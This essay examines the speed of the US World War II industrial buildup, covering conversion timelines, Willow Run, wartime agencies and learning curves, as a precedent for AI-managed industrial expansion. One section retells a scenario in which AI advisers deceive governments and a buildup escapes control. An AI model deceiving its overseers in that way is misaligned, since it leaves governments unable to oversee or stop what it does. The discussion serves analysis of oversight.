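# How fast states redirected industry in wartime, and what that implies for buildups managed by AI

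## The wartime buildups and why they are compared with an AI-managed one

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan turned large parts of their economies over to making weapons. Existing firms switched products, states paid for new factories, and millions of people took up war work. The American buildup was the largest. It started from very little military preparation and took place out of reach of enemy bombers, and by 1944 it supplied roughly 60 per cent of Allied combat munitions, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*.

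Writers on artificial intelligence use the wartime buildups either as a precedent for an AI-managed buildup or as a human baseline that one would have to exceed. An AI-managed buildup is a rapid expansion of industry in which AI systems do most of the design, planning and direction of work. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which superintelligent systems convert existing factories to make robots, as in the wartime conversion but faster because AI manages the whole process. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought's report on self-reinforcing growth in which automated factories build more automated factories, relies on the precedent less directly. Forethought expects existing factories to switch to making robots first, and refers readers to Benjamin Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up* for details, which cites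 the car companies that made tanks and planes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Todd that the war is the right comparison for a world where humans alone run the factories. Denain and Rivière (2026) use it that way in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout.

### What redirecting industry consisted of

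Part of the work was conversion, which meant switching existing plants, with their tools and workers, from civilian to military (or other new) products. The car industry was the main case. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, credits it with about a fifth of all US munitions, including more than half of the aircraft engines and 80 per cent of the tanks and tank parts. Smaller firms made more unusual changes. International Silver, which made tableware before the war, switched to surgical instruments, automatic rifles, shells and, at its peak, 3 million gasoline bombs a month. Losman and colleagues mention a maker of burial vaults that switched to 100-pound bombs.

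Converting existing factories could not supply enough, so the United States also began building new plants early. Gropman contrasts this with Germany, which at first increased arms production at the factories it already had. In 1940 Congress was not ready to pay for war factories outright, but it let firms write off the cost of a new munitions plant against tax over five years. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government financed most factory construction and generally left private companies to run the plants.

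New and converted plants both have a time-to-build, the unavoidable delay between ordering a product and getting it in volume. Design, tooling, construction and training cause this delay. Even a government with unlimited money has to wait for machine tools to arrive and for workers to learn to use them.

The remaining source of output was idle people and machines, and the United States had unusually many of both. Unemployment was still around 17 per cent at the end of the 1930s, factories were running far below capacity, and real national output in 1939 had only just regained its 1929 level. Losman and colleagues conclude that industry could at first absorb even massive government orders easily. According to Gropman, 5 million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, after two years of foreign war orders and nine months of Lend-Lease (the US programme that sent arms to allies).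 Germany had put its unemployed to work on arms and infrastructure years earlier.

This starting point affects what we can conclude from the American case. Losman and colleagues attribute almost all US war output to growth in total output and a fall in civilian investment. Consumer spending rose during the war, which Gropman describes as unique among the combatants. Some industries, above all carmaking, did switch from civilian to military goods, but the country as a whole added war production more than it replaced civilian production. A state that began at full employment would have to divert workers and machines from other uses, and would probably run into shortages sooner.

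Projections of AI-managed buildups also include forms of slack. In *AI 2027*, workers who have lost their jobs to AI move into the new factory zones, and Forethought likewise counts people moving from cognitive to manual work as a source of extra output. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow with present production methods, instead finds slack in the hours when today's plants stand empty, and uses round-the-clock wartime staffing as one benchmark.

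### The scale of the American buildup

Aircraft production is the usual example. US factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, a roughly 105-fold increase, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The size of the increase depends a good deal on what is measured. The Federal Reserve's output index for the aircraft industry, which Losman and colleagues reproduce, rose about 28-fold over the same period.

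For munitions in the narrow sense, the same set of indexes puts explosives and ammunition at nearly 22 times the 1939 level in 1942 and 38 times in 1943. Other industries moved much less:

| Output, 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 140 | 424 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminium | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
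| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |
| Clothing | 97 | 112 | 104 | 100 | 95 |

The industries that grew by the largest multiples were tiny in 1939. Steel, already a very big industry, only doubled. Anyone who uses the aircraft or ammunition figures as a yardstick for robots is therefore using the growth of a small industry that could draw on a large one, and should not expect the large one to grow as fast. Denain and Rivière give a similar warning about humanoid robots, whose output is now growing very fast from a very low base.

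The growth also began well before the United States entered the war. By 1941, ammunition output had quadrupled and shipbuilding had nearly quadrupled. War production made up 2 per cent of total US output in 1939, 10 per cent in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1943. The buildup looks faster when measured from Pearl Harbor than from 1939 or 1940, because the later starting date leaves out two years of preparation.

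Historians disagree about how much the economy as a whole grew. Gropman gives 52 per cent for real gross national product between 1939 and 1944, while the series in Losman and colleagues implies about 93 per cent. The gap presumably comes from how they adjust for prices, which is difficult when the government fixes prices and buys goods that no civilian market sells. Counts of planes and tons of steel are more reliable.

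### The agencies in charge

No single authority directed all this from the start. In under two and a half years President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up or revived six bodies to deal with some part of it:

- 9 August 1939: the War Resources Board. A panel of prominent men under Edward Stettinius of United States Steel reviewed the military's plan for mobilising industry. Roosevelt disbanded it in November.
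- May 1940: the National Defense Advisory Commission. Roosevelt revived it under a law of 1916, as Germany overran France and the Low Countries. It had seven members, no formal leader and no real authority.
- 7 January 1941: the Office of Production Management (OPM), under the industrialist William Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It could put defence orders for scarce metals ahead of others, but never gained control of civilian production.
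- April 1941: the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, under the economist Leon Henderson. Its job was to hold down prices and to share out among civilians whatever the military left over. OPM took over the civilian-supply work in August.
- Late August 1941: the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. It set policy for OPM on who should get scarce materials, and first met on 2 September.
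- 16 January 1942: the War Production Board (WPB), under Donald Nelson, formerly of the retailer Sears. It inherited the powers of OPM and of the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, and had nominal charge of all war production.

Gropman regards most of this sequence as wasted effort. Officers had spent the interwar years drafting plans for a single powerful administrator, but Roosevelt shelved them, then adopted something very similar in 1943. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of official history, argues instead that the highly centralised direction some people demanded in 1940 was neither essential nor politically possible until Pearl Harbor. The two views are closer than they look, since Gropman also explains why Roosevelt could not have got such powers from Congress in 1939. They differ mainly over how much the delay reduced output.

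Even the WPB was weaker in practice than its charter allowed. It could compel any producer to accept war orders and could requisition property, but Nelson left the buying of weapons to the Army and Navy. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) summarises the standard view that the agency lacked sufficient authority and relied on faulty techniques, at least at first. In May 1943 Roosevelt placed another body, the Office of War Mobilization, above it.

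### Steering a buildup and overseeing it

A buildup is steerable if a government can change its products and scale, and can stop it. It is overseeable if outsiders can understand it accurately and early enough to intervene. A buildup can have either property without the other, though people often call both "control".

A drone factory would be overseeable but not steerable if inspectors walked the floor every day and knew exactly what it made, but the owners ignored every order to stop and no one could enforce those orders. It would be steerable but not overseeable if the minister could halt production with one telephone call but received a report only once a year. The plant could then switch from delivery drones to armed ones and ship them for ten months before she found out.

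In the summer of 1941, American car plants were clearly using steel that the defence programme needed. In July, Leon Henderson, who headed the civilian-supply agency, ordered a cut in future car production. The Office of Production Management (OPM), whose staff came largely from industry, disputed his right to do so, and Roosevelt settled the dispute by giving OPM responsibility for civilian supply. Car output was cut that autumn, but the last civilian car left the line only on 10 February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. The government did eventually redirect the industry, but doing so fully took half a year and an attack on the country, even though the problem was known from the start.

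When the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board began dividing up raw materials, it had formal power over who received copper but no usable estimate of how much was needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, the services' joint planning body, had calculated that an army of 4 million would require 25,000 tons over the first two years of war. Gropman reports that the real requirement was nearly 1 million tons, about forty times as much. The estimate was an honest mistake, and more authority would not have helped an official who relied on it.

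AI 2027 describes a fictional buildup that people see but do not steer. The United States and China fill up with AI-designed weapons while other countries watch in horror, and the process appears to have "a momentum of its own". The governments also struggle with oversight because the AI systems advising them are deceiving them. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other, since a government with better inspection could still be unable to act on what it finds, and officials with a reliable off-switch could still not know when to use it.

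The war therefore offers evidence on three separate questions, and the evidence is not equally good for each.

The wartime buildups provide plentiful evidence of how quickly a state can raise the output of complicated goods when money is hardly a limit, because governments and firms counted what they made.

Control here means a government's ability to choose what factories produce and to end the buildup afterwards. The quarrels in Washington and the end of the war both bear on this. Denain and Rivière note that wartime output fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared. The American government was the main customer for weapons, so it could stop a production line by cancelling its orders. Cancelling orders would give a government less control in a buildup like the one in AI 2027, where most of the new factories' capacity goes into building more factories.

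Writers on the precedent discuss knowledge least, meaning whether officials understood what industry could do, what it was doing and what it would need next, and whether they found out in time to change course. Losman and colleagues point out that American officials entered the war without knowing what particular firms could produce. The government's own demands were also unclear. When Roosevelt called on industry in 1940 to prepare to build 50,000 aircraft a year, nobody told the commission advising him on production which types he wanted, or how many of each.

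## How long it took to convert and build factories

When Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, most of the factories that would make them did not exist. The best known is Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, where Ford Motor Company made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber. Although Ford was a carmaker, it made the bombers in a new building on a cleared woodlot rather than in a converted car factory, so the case mainly shows how long it takes to build and equip a plant.

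### Willow Run from order to full output

Ford started with an existing design, the B-24 bomber from Consolidated Aircraft of California. Consolidated had completed only seven by December 1940, when the Army turned its attention to the plane, according to Samantha Quigley of Warfare History Network. The next month Henry Ford and his manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, went to California to see how Consolidated worked. Sorensen spent a night in his hotel room planning a factory that would finish one bomber an hour. The goal until then had been one a day.

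Most of the dates below come from Don Sherman, a journalist who interviewed people who had designed, built and run the plant. The date of the letter of intent comes from the timeline *Chronology*, and the building's completion date comes from a museum caption, The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Willow Run Bomber Assembly Plant, 1942*. The peak rate comes from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces (AAF).

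| Date | Step | Months after letter of intent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | Army sends Ford a letter of intent | 0 |
| March 1941 | Ford gets a $3.4 million contract, clears the site and starts designing tools | 1 |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| November 1941 | Builders complete the main assembly building; production begins | 9 |
| August 1942 | First finished bomber | 18 |
| January 1943 | 31 bombers in the month | 23 |
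| June 1943 | 190 bombers in the month | 28 |
| August 1944 | 428 bombers in the month, the official peak | 42 |

Accounts differ slightly on the date of the first bomber. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* puts it within 14 months of ground-breaking, which would mean by June 1942. The official history counts deliveries from September.

Ford overlapped these steps as far as it could. It sent hundreds of design staff to California to work out which tools and dies it needed, and nearly 1,000 people worked around the clock on the most important tooling. The drawings took four months, at five miles of blueprints a day. The first plane still came a year and a half after the letter of intent, and production took ten more months to approach 200 planes a month.

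Ford's method made the tooling especially demanding. One 70-foot fixture held the centre section of the wing while machines carried out nearly 100 operations in a matter of hours, work that took 19 days at Consolidated. Tools like this are worth building only if the part stays the same, and the B-24 kept changing. The Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before Ford had finished a single plane, and more followed. Each change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and critics began calling the plant "Will it Run".

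To get around this, the AAF let factories keep building a standard model and sent the finished planes to modification centres for changes. The first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history. Because many planes needed more work after they left the factory, factory delivery dates make the process look somewhat quicker than it was.

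Hiring at Willow Run continued long after the building was finished. Employment climbed to 42,331 in 1943, including about 15,000 women, and most recruits needed training. Workers also left, so companies across the aircraft industry had to hire 2,100 people in 1942 to increase their workforce by 1,000.

In September 1943, two and a half years after the letter of intent, the AAF's Materiel Command was so worried about late deliveries that it suggested the government take over the plant's management. The War Department put heavy pressure on Ford instead.

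People usually remember Willow Run for making one bomber an hour, a rate The Henry Ford dates to April 1944 (Sherman says March), when workers built 453 planes in 468 working hours. With two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week, those hours took the whole month, so in calendar time the plant finished a bomber about every hour and a half. The 453 figure is higher than the official peak of 428, perhaps because it includes some of the kits of parts that Ford sent to other plants for assembly.

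Other sources give even higher figures for the record. Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"* gives 540 planes a month by the end of the war, and a second museum caption, *Interior of the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant during Construction, 1941*, gives 650 a month by the end of 1944. According to the museum's longer account, Ford planned to reach 650 a month, but the government cut the order first.

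Deliveries over the life of the plant are a better guide than its official peak rate. Ford delivered 6,791 complete bombers between September 1942 and June 1945, an average of about 200 a month, and four-fifths of them came in 1944 and 1945. At the official peak rate, the plant would have delivered more than twice as many over those 34 months.

### How long other plants took

*Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives average times for plants that supplied the AAF:

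| Task | Average months to full production |
|---|---|
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switching a working aircraft plant to a different type of plane | 28 |
| Building a new engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 |

Willow Run produced its first plane 16 months after ground-breaking, slightly faster than average. It reached its peak at 40 months, much later than the average of 31. That comparison is a little unfair because the peak was above the rate planners had asked for in 1941. The official history also says Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers.

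The averages imply about 13 months between a plant's first acceptable plane and full production. Using data from several countries, Stanley (1949), in *The time to achieve peak output with special reference to aircraft production*, reported a similar gap of 12 to 18 months between the first delivery and the planned peak rate. Such a slow increase was evidently normal for aircraft, so a forecast that covers only the time to the first plane leaves out a year or more.

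Converting car-engine factories to make aircraft engines saved no time over building new ones, because the special machinery needed took about as long to make as a new plant took to build. Machines and equipment accounted for 61 per cent of government spending on plants under the AAF, and buildings for 35 per cent. Across all types of plant, conversion was still usually faster than new construction, and it saved more time when more of the old machines could do the new job.

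Plants that switched from one plane to another lost less output than you might expect from the 28 months, because workers usually kept making the old type while they prepared for the new one.

### The car industry's changeover

The government cut car production in stages. On 3 May 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered a 20 per cent reduction for the model year starting in August. Because the cut would be measured against output in the previous twelve months, car makers spent the summer stockpiling steel and raising production to record levels. In August, after the dispute over who controlled civilian supply, government and industry agreed on a 43.4 per cent cut over the year. The WPB then ordered all production of passenger cars and light trucks to stop after 31 January 1942.

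By June 1942 the car industry had finished most of its conversion, and about 66 per cent of its machine tools were being used for war work. Five months was quick for a conversion, but the companies had a head start. They already held about $4 billion of munitions work when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and some had been building aircraft-engine plants for a year. High output came later, and the engine and airframe plants that car companies ran contributed most from 1943 to 1945.

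Before the changeover, car companies said that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions, while machine-tool makers and union leaders said 50 per cent. The companies were clearly too pessimistic, and the official history suggests that they tended to play down what was possible.

However, the 66 per cent covers every kind of war work, including trucks and tanks, so the share that suited aircraft was probably much lower. The Army Air Corps had concluded in October 1940 that car factories would need extensive alterations to provide the space and clearances for assembling planes. Carmakers with early aircraft-engine contracts did not use their working car plants either. Packard refitted an unused plant in Detroit, while Ford, Buick and Studebaker built new ones.

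Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, thought the industry could have switched earlier. In December 1940 he proposed using its idle capacity, which he put at half the total, to make 500 fighter planes a day without reducing car output. The government had dropped the idea by the end of January 1941. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* largely defends that decision. Bombers were the main shortage by then, and mass-producing the fighters of 1940 would have filled the air force with planes that soon became obsolete. The plan also assumed that car production could continue untouched, which the official history questions.

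Reuther was more accurate about the tools than the car companies were, though, and the industry had other reasons for waiting. It was having its best years since 1929, and no company would give up car production unless its competitors did the same. In early 1941 the government avoided this problem by paying for new plants. Large-scale conversion began only when the WPB's order applied to every company at once.

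Trucks were much simpler because an army truck is close to a civilian one, so factories could make it with little or no conversion. Motor vehicles and their parts accounted for more than 70 per cent of the car industry's munitions output in 1940 and more than 56 per cent in 1941, when the industry was still building its other war plants.

Converted car plants played a smaller part in aircraft production than the car industry's reputation suggests. Between 1940 and 1944, twelve greatly enlarged prewar aircraft plants produced more than half of total airframe weight, and new assembly plants, mostly in the Middle West, produced over 35 per cent. Subcontractors, nearly all of them automotive firms, made parts for these planes amounting to about 30 per cent of airframe weight. Car companies also built well over half of the aircraft engines, but most wartime engines came from new plants. According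 to the official history, the car industry contributed mainly managers and engineers, and machinery and buildings to a lesser extent.

### What the monthly figures show

The WPB kept a monthly index of munitions output that valued each item at a fixed price to exclude inflation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used it to look for months when output growth sped up or slowed down.

Their main test models each month's change in output, Δy, as depending on the changes in the months before:

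Δyₜ = θ₀ + θ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + θₚΔyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here ε is random variation, and the average monthly change is θ₀ / (1 − θ₁ − … − θₚ). The test checks every possible month to find where a lasting shift in θ₀ fits the data best. If the shift is statistically significant, it counts as a break in the trend. For ammunition, they looked for breaks in a straight-line trend instead. They also checked the results with a second method that allows several breaks at once.

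| Series | Breaks | Average monthly change in each period, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| All munitions | January 1942, December 1943 | 0.65, then 4.35, then −0.77 |
| Aircraft | January 1942, April 1944 | 0.59, then 4.96, then −4.44 |
| Ships | January 1942, November 1943 | 0.71, then 4.50, then −1.43 |
| Communication equipment | January 1942, January 1944 | 0.41, then 5.29, then −1.41 |
| Guns | January 1942, January 1943, December 1943 | 0.59, then 6.17, then 2.00, then −2.54 |
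| Ammunition | January 1942, February 1943, December 1943 | 0.93, then 2.45, then 2.84, then 2.49 |
| Combat and motor vehicles | None | 1.73 throughout |

Nearly every series speeds up in January 1942 and starts to fall in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition kept rising, more slowly, until January 1945, because heavy fighting in Europe came late and the Allies had underestimated how long Germany and Japan would hold out. Vehicles have no break at all. Landon-Lane and Rockoff put this down to trucks, which the Army could buy from civilian production lines without waiting for new or converted factories. (A leftover category of other supplies gave different results under the two methods.)

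Annual totals hide the levelling-off, since the United States made more munitions in 1944 than in 1943. Quarterly estimates by the economist Simon Kuznets show war output levelling off even earlier, growing only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

The break in January 1942 came too soon for factories ordered after Pearl Harbor to have caused it. The extra output must have come mostly from plants and extensions that were already finished or nearly finished, and from running them harder. Round-the-clock production became standard practice after the attack, according to Harr's *Industry and World War II*.

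*Expansion of Aircraft Production* concludes that the United States could have made more munitions in 1944 than it did, but the armed forces did not need them. The later fall in output therefore does not mean that American industry had reached its physical limit. The months from first order to peak measure how long it took to meet the armed forces' needs, and output might have kept rising if they had needed more.

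### How much of the delay was unavoidable

Against the standard view that weak agencies caused the slow start, Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the early delay may simply have been time-to-build.

The record of the aircraft plants supports them. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. The government signed construction contracts for four bomber assembly plants, at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha, in February and March 1941. In December 1942 they were still working at 20 per cent of capacity or less. Adding the average of 31 months to the contract dates gives the autumn of 1943, shortly before total munitions output levelled off.

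But time-to-build explains only the delay after an order, and some orders came late. In June 1940 Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33. Congress replaced the profit limit in October. Harr adds that the armed services had to use competitive bidding until July, and that banks would not finance new plants without firm contracts. Political and commercial obstacles therefore caused part of the nine-month delay between Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes and the first of the four bomber-plant contracts, and different decisions could have shortened it.

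### When to start counting

The answer to "how long did the buildup take?" depends heavily on when it began. These are the months from several possible starting points to December 1943, when total munitions output stopped rising, and to March 1944, when aircraft output peaked:

| Starting point | To December 1943 | To March 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938: Britain orders 200 Hudson bombers from Lockheed | 66 | 69 |
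| September 1939: war begins in Europe | 51 | 54 |
| May 1940: Roosevelt calls for 50,000 planes a year | 43 | 46 |
| October 1940: Congress replaces the profit limit | 38 | 41 |
| December 1941: attack on Pearl Harbor | 24 | 27 |

May 1940 is the most reasonable starting point for the American programme. *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history, says that the United States took no further decisive steps to rearm in the eight months after Germany invaded Poland. The buildup took a little over three and a half years if counted from May 1940, or two years if counted from Pearl Harbor.

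Even measuring from May 1940 leaves out some preparation. British and French orders had been paying for new American aircraft plants since before the war, and by early 1941 they had roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines. The official history estimates that this foreign money brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year.

Designing the weapons took even longer. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, every plane the AAF fought with was in production or development before Pearl Harbor, and the time from first idea to combat was rarely less than three years. Even a fast project took about that long. Republic Aviation began designing the P-47 Thunderbolt fighter in July 1940 and within ten months had an experimental model flying and the beginnings of a production line, but the plane did not enter combat until 1943.

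## How fast costs fell with experience

As American factories approached full output, each plane, ship or truck took less work to make. The five B-17 bombers that Boeing delivered in September 1941 each took about 71 worker-years of direct labour, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. By August 1944, a B-17 took fewer than eight. Economists have used wartime records like these ever since to estimate how much cheaper a product becomes as its makers gain experience.

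How much a fast buildup can save depends on why costs fell. If experience alone lowers costs, a government can get cheap weapons or robots quickly by ordering many at once. If costs also depend on improvements that take time, such as new machinery or ideas from other industries, a rushed buildup will save less than the wartime learning curves suggest.

### Wright's law

Wright's law is the rule that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published it in 1936. As a formula:

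c(n) = c(1) × n⁻ᵇ

Here c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, c(1) is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, equals 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

A learning rate of 20 per cent means that b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The 1,000th costs about $11. The next doubling takes another 1,000 units, and the cost falls only to about $9.

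New industries therefore cut their unit costs much more than established ones do for the same additional output. At the same learning rate, a firm that has made 10 units will cut its unit cost by 77 per cent by making 990 more, while a firm that has made 10,000 will cut its unit cost by about 3 per cent.

American industry entered the war with much more experience of making some products than others. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, estimate that it made about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. For trucks, their *Online Appendix* (2021) puts earlier output at about twice the wartime total. On those figures, cumulative output grew sixfold for aircraft but only by half for trucks. If each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 20 per cent, the cost of aircraft would fall by 44 per cent and the cost of trucks by 12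 per cent. The prices that the Army's Quartermaster branch paid for clothing and other common goods actually rose during the war.

Wright's own evidence was thin, since one of his cases covered fewer than 150 planes and another fewer than 40. He attributed the savings partly to workers' growing skill, but also to fewer design changes, set-up time spread over more planes, and better tooling that let firms use less skilled workers. A learning curve can therefore include savings that don't come from learning in the everyday sense. Even so, the government often relied on Wright's law when it negotiated prices, and Wright headed American aircraft production during the war.

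### The B-17

Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made almost nothing but B-17s and sold them all to one customer. The records cover 40 months and include direct labour by both Boeing and its subcontractors. Average hours per airframe fell from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, a drop of 89 per cent. A simple regression of hours on cumulative output gives a learning rate of 27.9 per cent.

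The price of the B-17 fell much less than the labour hours needed to build it. The government paid $242,200 for the first B-17E and $144,824 for the last B-17G, a drop of 40 per cent. Materials made up most of a plane's total cost, and Boeing had also greatly improved the aircraft. Many of the best-known wartime studies measure labour hours, so their learning rates probably overstate how fast total cost fell.

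The B-17 record also poses a problem for Wright's law, which predicts that hours per airframe keep falling as cumulative output grows. Boeing delivered 362 bombers in March 1944 but 100 in December, and hours per airframe rose to 21,357 over the second half of the year, even though cumulative output was still growing. When Mishina added capital, monthly output and other variables to the regression, the estimate of b for cumulative output shrank from 0.472 to 0.052, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

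Boeing was converting the plant to the larger B-29 at the time, and this disruption may explain some of the lost efficiency. Ford had a similar drop in output of its M-20 armoured car, but the hours per car kept falling. It made 400 in September 1943 and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Lafond and colleagues, who found the M-20 figures in Ford's archives, report that Mishina's result does not hold across their larger set of products.

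### Liberty ships

American yards built large numbers of Liberty cargo ships to a standard design, which makes the yards fairly easy to compare. In 1945, Searle published monthly labour figures for 2,458 of these ships, covering December 1941 to December 1944. Searle found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered a lot.

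In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping analysed the same ships with a production function, an equation that relates output to labour and capital. He attributed the large fall in labour hours to learning by workers and by the yards as organisations.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used better records of investment and ship quality from the National Archives. The new investment figures changed the estimated rate of learning considerably, because yards had added equipment while they gained experience, and earlier researchers had credited experience with some of the gains from equipment. The yards had also achieved part of their measured productivity growth by letting quality decline. Lafond and colleagues take Thompson's work to mean that labour productivity rose mostly because of the extra capital.

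Experience can also fade. Linda Argote and colleagues concluded in 1990 that wartime shipyards quickly lost much of what they had learned and gained only a little from each other's experience. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that a commercial aircraft maker's past experience lost about 5 per cent of its value each month, and that only some of it carried over to the next model.

At that rate, a factory that closed for a year would keep just over half of its effective experience. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, its unit cost would be about 22 per cent higher when it reopened. Pausing a buildup would therefore raise unit costs even if every machine stayed in place, at least where the experience is in people's knowledge and habits.

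### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Researchers usually estimate a learning rate by comparing unit cost with cumulative output. The estimate can be badly wrong because falling costs also raise output, since cheaper products sell better.

Suppose that experience has no effect at all on the cost of some product. Its cost falls by 5 per cent a year because its materials keep improving. Sales grow by 10 per cent a year, half of that because the price is falling and half because more people want the product anyway. Cost then falls by about half a per cent for every 1 per cent increase in cumulative output, and the usual method gives a learning rate of 29 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. (This example uses a model that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2014.)

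Including time in the regression, to account for improvements that would have happened anyway, does not work well with most peacetime data. When output grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in almost a straight line over time. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, and small changes in method give very different answers.

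Wartime data avoid much of this difficulty. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. The armed forces also ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price. In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were only three criteria. Speed of delivery came first, and price was no longer on the list.

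### Experience against time

Lafond and colleagues used the wartime data to estimate both effects together. Their model adds a time trend to Wright's law:

cₜ = c₀ Zₜ⁻ᵇ e⁻ᵃᵗ

Z is cumulative output and t is time in months. As before, b measures the effect of experience. The new term, a, is the rate at which cost falls each month regardless of how many units the maker has produced. If a is zero, the equation reduces to Wright's law.

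The model's estimates come mainly from changes in cost and experience in three sets of data. The first records monthly labour hours for 152 products or production lines, mostly aircraft. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the third tracks the contract prices that branches of the War Department paid. Z includes an estimate of industry's prewar output for the unit costs and contract prices, but not for the labour hours.

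| Data | Average fall in cost per month | b | Fall per doubling of experience | Time trend per month | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The published version of the paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress mattered about equally. That is a fair average, but the three datasets differ widely. Experience accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in labour hours and less than half of the fall in unit costs.

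The labour figures give the firmest results, though they come from an industry that improved unusually fast. The contract prices are much weaker evidence. When the model includes both experience and a time trend, neither has a statistically significant effect on prices, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The split between experience and the time trend also depends on how much experience industry had before the war, which is partly guesswork. Under plausible assumptions, the time trend's share could be as high as about 70 per cent.

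The causes of the time trend are also unclear. Time does not lower costs by itself, so the trend must reflect other improvements, such as research, better machinery and methods borrowed from other firms. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research spending for individual products and do not try to separate these causes. They cite Bahk and Gort (1993), who found that the effect of calendar time disappeared once they accounted for how new a plant's equipment was. If that was also true in the war, much of the time trend came from better machines, which somebody first had to design and build.

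American war contractors had fairly weak reasons to cut costs. Many contracts reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, and the government could renegotiate prices afterwards to remove excess profit. The main reward for efficiency was the prospect of more orders. If firms had been able to keep what they saved, they might have cut costs faster, but they would also have had more reason to worry about whether demand would last.

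### Making the same number in a third of the time

The model gives a rough idea of how much a rushed buildup would lose. In this illustration, which is not a result from Lafond and colleagues, two factories each start with a unit cost of 100 and increase their cumulative output sixteenfold (four doublings), one in 36 months and the other in 12.

| Estimates used | Unit cost after 36 months | Unit cost after 12 months | Extra cost per unit in the faster factory |
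|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 25 | 42 | 70% |
| Unit costs | 74 | 82 | 10% |
| Contract prices | 65 | 71 | 10% |

Under Wright's law alone, both factories would finish with the same unit cost. In this model, the faster one misses 24 months of outside improvement, so its final cost is e²⁴ᵃ times the slower one's, regardless of the number of doublings.

By the labour estimates, the faster factory still cuts its hours per unit by more than half in a single year. Its unit cost falls sooner than the slower factory's, but is higher once each has made the full number.

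This calculation assumes that tripling the rate of production has no effect of its own. Lafond and colleagues found that monthly output made almost no difference once they allowed for experience and time, but they studied output at wartime rates, and a factory working three times as fast might run into new problems. The calculation also keeps the time trend fixed, though AI systems could steepen it if they sped up research and the design of machinery. These outside improvements would have to arrive three times as fast to remove the penalty completely. An experience curve for robots can also hide an assumption about how fast everything else improves.

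### Why strained plants improved more

Explaining falling costs only by time and experience leaves out managers' decisions. A plant with plenty of spare capacity can fill a large order by adding a shift. A plant near capacity has to pay for overtime, which usually cost aircraft makers 50 per cent extra, so reorganising the work may be cheaper.

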